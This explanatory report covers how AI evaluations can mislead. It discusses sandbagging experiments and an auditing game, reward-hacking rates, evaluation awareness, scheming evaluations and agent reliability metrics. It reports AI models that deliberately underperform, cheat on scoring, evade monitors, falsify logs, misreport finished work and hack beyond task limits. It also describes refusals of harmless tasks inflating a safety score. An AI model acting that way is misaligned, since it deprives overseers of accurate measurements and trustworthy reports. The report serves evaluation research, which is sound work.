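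Even a model's stated intention to fail doesn't prove that it held back. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models working on programming tasks wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. Such a statement would give a tester good reason to investigate the model, but the score might still be accurate.

### Models with a known hidden ability

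Researchers can't tell how well a detection method works unless they know which models are sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by building models with hidden abilities of known size. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password gives the model's true ability, and the score without it is what an unsuspecting evaluator would see. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

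The tests covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. When the task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a complete solution. On the critiques, fine-tuning on reference answers raised the score quickly, but never to the level the model reached with the password.

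Training on demonstrations from one locked area of mathematics also restored performance in the other locked areas, often even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance in the locked ones.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also studied abilities hidden behind passwords. Taylor and colleagues cite it as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples recovers these abilities, and as one of several cases in which training a model to stop refusing also recovered them. According to Taylor and colleagues, earlier studies of the second method often used training examples that closely resembled the evaluation, which makes success more likely.

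### A contest between hiders and testers

In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model was holding back. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is holding back, and may wrongly conclude that an honest one is. Taylor's team, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, therefore staged an auditing game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models sandbagged and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

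Every sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. Suppose the password changes 15 wrong answers to right and 5 right answers to wrong. The gain is 10 points, and chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. If the numbers are 20 and 10, the gain is still 10 points, but chance could more easily explain it and the model would not qualify. The password also could not contain any help with the task.

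The harmless models were decoys. The red team could give them odd habits as long as their scores on the game's tests fell no more than five points below the original models' scores. A referee checked that the decoys showed no obvious signs of bad intent. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was. It also had to give understandable evidence for every accusation.

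In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused none of the three harmless models. The final game was much harder. In its first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which check a model's activations for signs of deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

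| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After phase one, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules rewarded confident answers, but that doesn't explain why it was wrong about so many models.

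Reading transcripts led to both missed sandbagging and false alarms. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model because the red team had trained it to imitate one. An automated reader flagged Baobab as suspicious partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected Yew to perform better because it was larger, and took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

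Changing the prompt worked little better. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, which rightly made the blue team suspicious. But some harmless models gained more than Cedar, sometimes from irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. The probes clearly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Fine-tuning on one correct solution was the most successful method. It raised Cedar's score above the one Cedar reached with its password, and the blue team reversed its verdict. The team ran out of time before it could try the same method with Oak on the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious of Oak, even though its original suspicion was correct. When the researchers later trained Oak on a hacking solution, Oak's score rose by about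 35 points.

Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden ability in either sandbagger. After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever suppresses a skill. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it was not. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger reliably.

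The study covered only ten models across the two games and had a single blue team, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate. But it shows that skilled evaluators can spend 160 person-hours on five models and still miss a sandbagging model and wrongly flag every harmless one.

### What training on good demonstrations can establish

One worked solution contains far too little information to teach a model to program. If the model then performs much better on new problems, it almost certainly had most of the skill already. Testers also don't need to know why the model was doing badly, so the check helps with poor elicitation as well as sandbagging.

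For the same reason, training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one demonstration raised harmless Baobab's score on GPQA by 10 points, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The size of the gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but entering its password raised its score by only 13. The blue team trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation, which also favours versions that scored well by luck. In tic-tac-toe, almost any model could reach a near-perfect score after training, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

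Evaluators can accept these ambiguities when judging how dangerous a model is, because the higher score matters whatever caused it. They need other evidence to judge whether the developer or the model was deceptive.

The method also depends on good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but often stayed well below their true ability, however many examples they received. The researchers note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even the best human demonstrations may have the same problem if a model is better than any available expert. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write a good demonstration. Training reasoning models on another model's solutions could also disrupt their own style of reasoning.

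Reinforcement learning can help when testers can recognise a good answer but cannot write one. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces those that succeed. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had a model write 640 solutions in each round and trained it on the best 64. A round yields about 64 good examples if 10% of the attempts are correct, but most rounds yield none if only 0.1% are. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from. It did worse on mathematics when the model imitated a very weak one and almost never reached a correct answer. A model that underperformed consistently enough could also block this kind of training by leaving too few successes to reinforce.

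Testers need to train a model on the task they are worried about, because training on other tasks may not reveal what it can do. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training on other tasks had almost no effect on Oak, which sandbagged selectively.

### How developers screen their own tests

Anthropic mainly relies on reading transcripts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a "lightweight" audit of 800 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. 500 came from a helpful-only version on chemical and biological tests, where refusals would otherwise lower the scores, and 300 came from Mythos 5.1 itself on cyber tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. Only one scored above 2 for strange behaviour in general,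 for a badly formed tool call followed by gibberish, which Anthropic did not consider deliberate.

The company had screened an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a similar way. According to *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary, that review covered 1,000 transcripts, and the grader looked for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

These results make clumsy or openly planned sandbagging unlikely in the tests Anthropic sampled. They are much weaker evidence against sandbagging by a model that fails convincingly, since the blue team also read transcripts with automated help and cleared Cedar. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

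OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. Even so, if a monitor misses sandbagging that testers deliberately induced, the absence of a flag in an ordinary test is weak evidence that the model was trying. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond a model's written reasoning.

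Anthropic makes a broader argument in its risk reports. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat, and lists as a limitation that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. By November, Anthropic had found stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.2 but judged that its argument still held, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card. The commentator broadly agrees, but worries that a series of small updates could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible.

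Developers have the weights, so they could run a stronger check. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on correct demonstrations of the tests themselves. Readers of a developer's assessment should therefore look for a fine-tuned score on each dangerous-capability test and for the source and quality of the demonstrations. If the assessment reports only a review of transcripts, a model like Cedar could have passed while holding back.

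### Whether trained sandbaggers resemble real ones

People had trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so neither model had to decide anything. A model that chose to sandbag would have to work out which tests to fail and how badly, and it might do so in its written reasoning. Experiments on models trained to underperform may therefore reveal little about models that choose to.

The effect of this difference depends on the method. The trained models may be unrealistically hard to catch by reading transcripts, because they have no plan to write down. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without special training, though they decline to offer strong assurances. The later Astra result makes this view less reassuring, because the model evaded detection when pushed to.

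Models trained to hide a skill may be unrealistically easy to unlock with fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models specifically on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to bring back, and a simple rule controlled when the models used it. In their small experiment with toy models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as locks added later, although the total was still small. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might also perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and continue to underperform elsewhere.

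There is some evidence of sandbagging without a password. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Its deceptive tendencies were weaker than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and depended heavily on the goals that testers put in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The tests used constructed situations, so they show that a goal and a reason to sandbag can be enough to make a model do it, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary evaluation.

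The objection is weakest when a dishonest developer is suspected of hiding a model's abilities, because the developer could train the model much as the red team did. It is stronger when the model itself is suspected of holding back. Even then, a large improvement on new problems after one demonstration is strong evidence of unused ability. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence of inability, because the method has been shown to work mainly on models that researchers locked.

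## Checking whether test results carry over to real use

A model that does its best on a test can still behave quite differently in real use. The test may measure something other than its name suggests, or the model may have seen the answers beforehand, cheated, or changed its behaviour because it recognised a test. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because a score the model got by seeing the answers or cheating is little help in predicting how it will do in real use.

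### What the test measures

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. Evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards institute, describe a practical version of this requirement, in which the tasks and scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and be hard for the model to game.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for and counts a project as a success only if the result is at least as good as a human professional's.

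The 33-point difference shows how badly a company could go wrong if it read 74.2% as the share of expert work that the model can do, though it doesn't measure the size of the evaluation gap because the two tests contain different tasks. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a freelance client may write a vague brief and attach a folder of files, and one careless mistake near the end can spoil a week's work. The lower score may rise, since the best agent managed only 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. The index is also still a test, and an agent that can deliver a good one-off project may struggle in a job where priorities change every week.

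A reader can check construct validity by listing what the real job requires and seeing which of those requirements the test includes. The scoring rule also needs checking. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, calculates its safety score without counting tasks the agent couldn't do or harmless tasks it refused. An agent that refused 90 of 100 harmless tasks and did the other ten safely could therefore get a perfect safety score while being almost useless.

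### Leaked questions and faulty answer keys

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Any benchmark published on the internet is at risk. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. To check for contamination, testers can reword the questions, write new ones after the developer has finished collecting training data, or keep a private set. If one model's score falls much further than other models' scores on the new questions, it was probably trained on the old ones.

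An agent can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench, the software repair benchmark, gives an agent a copy of a real project with a bug that programmers have since fixed. In some tasks, the project's version history still contained the fix, so an agent could look it up instead of working it out. NIST notes that because SWE-bench publishes records of what the agents did, outsiders could later assess how the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

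Private questions prevent most contamination, but their answer keys can still be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of them, but graders at first marked several of its answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. With 50 questions, each wrong answer in the key can lower a model's score by two percentage points.

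Errors in answer keys matter more as models improve, because they limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the model may have memorised the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

### Scores earned by cheating

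Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task. The security startup Gray Swan measures it in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. The rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

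According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day of ordinary work. An agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice a day at Fable 5.2's rate, and once every two or three days at Astra's. These figures assume that agents are as likely to cheat in ordinary work as in the test scenarios, which may not be true.

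*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from another benchmark for the same behaviour, which Goodhart Labs is developing. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas the two were level in Gray Swan's results. Cheating rates depend heavily on which loopholes the testers provide, so they are comparable only within one benchmark.

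A capability score can also change greatly depending on how cheated runs are counted. When METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests* (2026). METR did not consider this a robust measurement. Counting cheated runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. An assessment should report both figures and the number of cheated runs.

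In *Evaluation Exploitation in Codex CLI Workflows* (2026), Chen and colleagues gave 34 tasks to 13 coding agents. The agents exploited the scoring in 403 of 1,326 runs, or about 30%, and at least once on every task.

NIST had language models search the transcripts for cheating because there were too many for people to read. Someone still has to compare what the agent wrote with what it did. When peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's account was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

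### How testers measure evaluation awareness

A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model behaves equally well outside tests. METR has warned that future models that show far fewer bad tendencies may have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming safer. This concern depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Testers can measure awareness in several ways, but each captures only part of it.

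The most common method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, studied models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI using a test, originally developed by Anthropic, that puts a model in fictional scenarios that threaten its goals or its continued operation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that test awareness among Chinese models had risen from almost nothing within a few months, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%.

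Constantin also reports that the Chinese models adjusted their behaviour, but an awareness score of 60% doesn't measure how much the behaviour changed. The test is popular, so descriptions of its scenarios may be in some models' training data, which would make it easier to recognise than a new test.

Counting how often models say they suspect a test misses cases where a model notices the test but does not say so. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast, a news site. The count cannot show whether the newer model suspected tests less often or mentioned its suspicions less often.

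OpenAI's researchers have the same difficulty with their own training runs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines metagaming, which is a model's reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored. During part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Later, in one test of whether a model would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. The model also used odd words for oversight, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which a simple keyword search would miss.

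Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it is being tested, rather than wait for it to remark on this. Researchers from the training programme MATS and Apollo Research collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The models did much better than chance. But according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they guessed "test" too often, and the question itself could lead a model to suspect a test. A model that called every transcript a test would identify every test correctly, so the share of tests identified means little without the rate of false alarms. A correct answer also shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked, not that it does so unprompted.

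The third approach is to present the same task in two ways, one more like a test than the other, and compare the behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) defines a "safety validity gap" for a measure S, such as the refusal rate, in two contexts c₁ and c₂ that match in meaning:

SVG = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

For example, if a model refuses 80% of harmful requests that look real and 65% of the same requests when they look hypothetical, the gap is 15 percentage points. The researchers also make the same comparison with harmless requests, for which the gap should be close to zero. A large gap there would suggest a fault in the experiment.

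This method measures the effect that matters most to an assessor, but the effect may have a mundane cause. For example, a model may react to unusual formatting without having any concept of a test. A small gap can also mislead, because the model may treat both versions as tests. The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the difference, so readers need the two original rates to see whether the test made the model look safer or more dangerous.

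Anthropic has also looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. Researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

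Anthropic reported that internal evidence linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how the choices changed. This is a serious omission because the audit was too favourable if the awareness made Mythos 5.2 more careful, but too harsh if it led the model to play along with an obviously fictional scenario.

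### A safety test that models failed more often than real work

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they notice a test. The two OpenAI researchers checked whether agents responded safely to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, comparing results from a safety test with similar decisions in real use. The test measured whether agents respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to the news site Infobae.

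All six models had lower success rates in the test than in comparable real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also wrote that someone was evaluating them much more often in the test (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6% to 23.5%).

Even Hsu and Arnesen's real-use figures may seem high next to those of Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked different models and counted only cases that a person had confirmed. Hsu and Arnesen also selected moments when an agent met a warning or an obstacle, which is when a model would have most reason to suspect a test.

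The models' results were closely related to their guesses about the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist prompt injection and 46.1% overall. Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, so a model on guard against it may dismiss a genuine warning as a trick.

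These figures alone don't show that the guess caused the failure, because the most confusing tasks may have led models both to guess wrongly and to fail. Hsu and Arnesen tested this by changing what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rose substantially when they told it the correct objective and fell when they told it the wrong one.

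The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can change its result, but weaker evidence that those beliefs explain the whole gap between the test and real use. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the test cases may have been harder. Six models from one company are also a small sample. Still, the models with the largest gaps were those that most often stated a wrong objective, which fits the explanation.

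The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose the safer of two models, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning.

### Bias in both directions

The experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 that peralice published in November 2026 suggests the opposite. The task offered a tempting shortcut, which Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs with the original prompt. When peralice added one line at the top saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

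peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. It used a single environment, and peralice chose this particular line because it seemed the most telling of those in an earlier experiment. Few real tests would announce themselves so plainly. Even so, a fivefold fall is hard to dismiss.

The result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing an evaluation had no effect, because peralice's line also hinted strongly at the evaluation's purpose. A benchmark of "agent behaviour" is more likely to penalise cheating than to reward it. Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint, in which case both studies show the effect of what a model believes its objective to be. A useful next experiment would compare telling the model only "this is a benchmark" with telling it different things that the benchmark measures.

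Other studies support the idea that the direction of the bias depends on what the model believes. *V³AST-Bench* warns that an agent that thinks it is in a performance test may put finishing the task above safety, while one that suspects a safety test may refuse work it could do safely. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. They studied such effects by changing internal signals of test awareness in several models.

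*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks in chat and in control of a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. If suspicion made the model more cautious, the simulation would understate the danger of letting it control a real robot. But the episodes also differed in other ways, and an especially obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model wrote that the scenario was a simulated evaluation and that refusing to pour a liquid might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to pour it and did so.

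A model can also correctly believe it is being tested and still do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity evaluation tried to obtain information about the evaluation. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had recognised the test, which was public and well known, according to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces the incident with other models. In the reproduction, agents most often guessed that the task was impossible and designed to see whether they would invent an answer. One model, GLM 5.2, concluded that the task tested its capabilities, which encouraged it to try hacks outside the task's limits. The researchers think awareness of being tested affected their results but was not the main cause of the behaviour. Assessors therefore cannot dismiss bad conduct in a test just because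 the model knew it was being tested.

### The dispute over scheming evaluations

Beliefs about a test are especially troublesome in research on scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, mainly from AISI, compared this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Those experiments produced striking stories about individual animals, but more systematic analysis later suggested that much of the apparent language came from apes imitating their trainers or being prompted by them.

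Summerfield and colleagues argued that scheming research was repeating several of these mistakes. It relied too much on anecdotes, such as a single dramatic transcript, and often lacked control conditions that could rule out simpler explanations. It had no clear theory of what counted as scheming, and it described models in terms of human desires and intentions. If a prompt tells a model to pursue a goal at all costs and the model then deceives someone, the result may show only that the model follows instructions.

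Researchers who run such tests made their own case two months later in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with Apollo Research. They defined covert action as the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task, and measured how often it occurred across many tests. Special training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. They said they had no evidence that models in use could suddenly begin harmful scheming, but they wanted to prepare for more capable models that might.

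Definitions and rates address much of the complaint about anecdotes. The complaint about controls is harder to address, because the rate could also have fallen from 13% to 0.4% if the model had become better at recognising tests. The researchers acknowledged that this might have affected their results.

Later work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya included a better control. In one test, they told a model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the control, scoring below the same threshold would block release. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the version that rewarded underperformance, so it is unlikely that the model simply talked more about tests in general. The result doesn't show that the model had a secret aim, and the researchers say the reasons for the misbehaviour in their tests were unclear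 from the written reasoning.

The critics' advice therefore remains useful for interpreting scheming results. If a test strongly pushes a model towards a goal, the resulting rate measures behaviour under that pressure. The 95.2% from the log-falsification test, for example, isn't an estimate of how often the model would falsify logs at work. A claim about the model's motives also needs a control in which the supposed motive is absent.

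### How far realistic test environments help

If models behave differently when a test looks artificial, an obvious remedy is to make it look real. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried the most direct version in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as models in real use did, and far less often than in traditional tests.

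The forecasts were useful but uneven. In 13 comparisons where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to beat.

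The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A more realistic environment can therefore make a forecast much more accurate, even when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

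Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools interact with a changing world. If an agent deletes a file and a simulated tool later lists it as present, the model has a clue that the environment is fake. OpenAI warns that such inconsistencies can expose even a test based on real work, and that a setting that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also builds scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure, but says that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that it will keep other lines of argument.

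Researchers can check how models behave in real use without a simulation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang et al., 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent converting a set of software tests deleted one that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. These figures describe actual conduct, but researchers can collect them only after people have started to rely on the model, and they include only the cases that monitors detect.

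Developers can turn these discoveries into better tests. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built tests from the observed failures. Improving results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use, evidence that most benchmarks lack. Outside evaluators can rarely access private records, so they depend more on public collections of conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on one such collection, WildChat, were weaker but still informative.

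Realistic environments are therefore most convincing for ordinary conversations, where testers can replay real cases and compare the forecast with what happens later. They are less convincing for agents with complicated tools, and least convincing for events that nobody could safely stage, such as an opportunity to steal a model's weights. For those, testers can at least measure how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the test. cheema calls a lack of such dependence "evaluation invariance". Testers can check for it by running the same task several times with different stated objectives, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the results barely change, the model's awareness of being tested is less of a concern. If one sentence can change them as much as it changed Fable 5.2's, an assessor should treat a good score as evidence of how the model behaves when observed, and look for separate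 evidence of its behaviour at other times.

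## Measuring reliability over repeated runs and long tasks

Even a test that closely resembles real use usually produces an average, such as the share of tasks an agent completed. An average gives little information about reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

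### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, every time it tries. Agent B always completes the same 90 tasks and never completes the other ten. If testers run each task once, both agents score about 90%, so the results don't distinguish them.

Repeated runs do. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. For eight attempts, agent A's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, while agent B's is still 90%. (On pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, agent A does better.) If a tester makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate is

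pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%.

Agent B is easier to manage because its users can learn which ten tasks it fails and give those to someone else, while agent A's users can't predict which run will fail. But if agent A's users can recognise a failure and safely try again, one retry raises its success rate to 99%. Retrying doesn't help agent B, which fails the same ten tasks every time. Asking a second copy of the model to check the work may not help much either. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

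### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser's team at Princeton University studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1. The table lists the main metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
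| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy in changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation) |

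The formula for consistency gives 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and agent B scores 1. A customer-service agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs scores 0.04 on that request. Agent B's perfect score includes the ten tasks it always fails, so readers need to see accuracy alongside consistency.

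The number of runs also affects this score. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few runs, chance makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Agent A would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent whose every run was a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier version of the paper had a larger error that made scores too low. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, the original formula gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome.

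Consistency has two further parts. One compares the types and order of actions an agent takes from run to run. The other measures how much the cost varies, using exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. An agent whose costs have a standard deviation of half their mean scores 0.61. An agent that spends 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on an identical request the next is hard to budget for, even if it succeeds both times.

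To measure robustness, the team made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of data and reworded the instructions. An agent that scores 80% normally and 68% with reworded instructions gets a robustness score of 0.85 for rewording (68 divided by 80).

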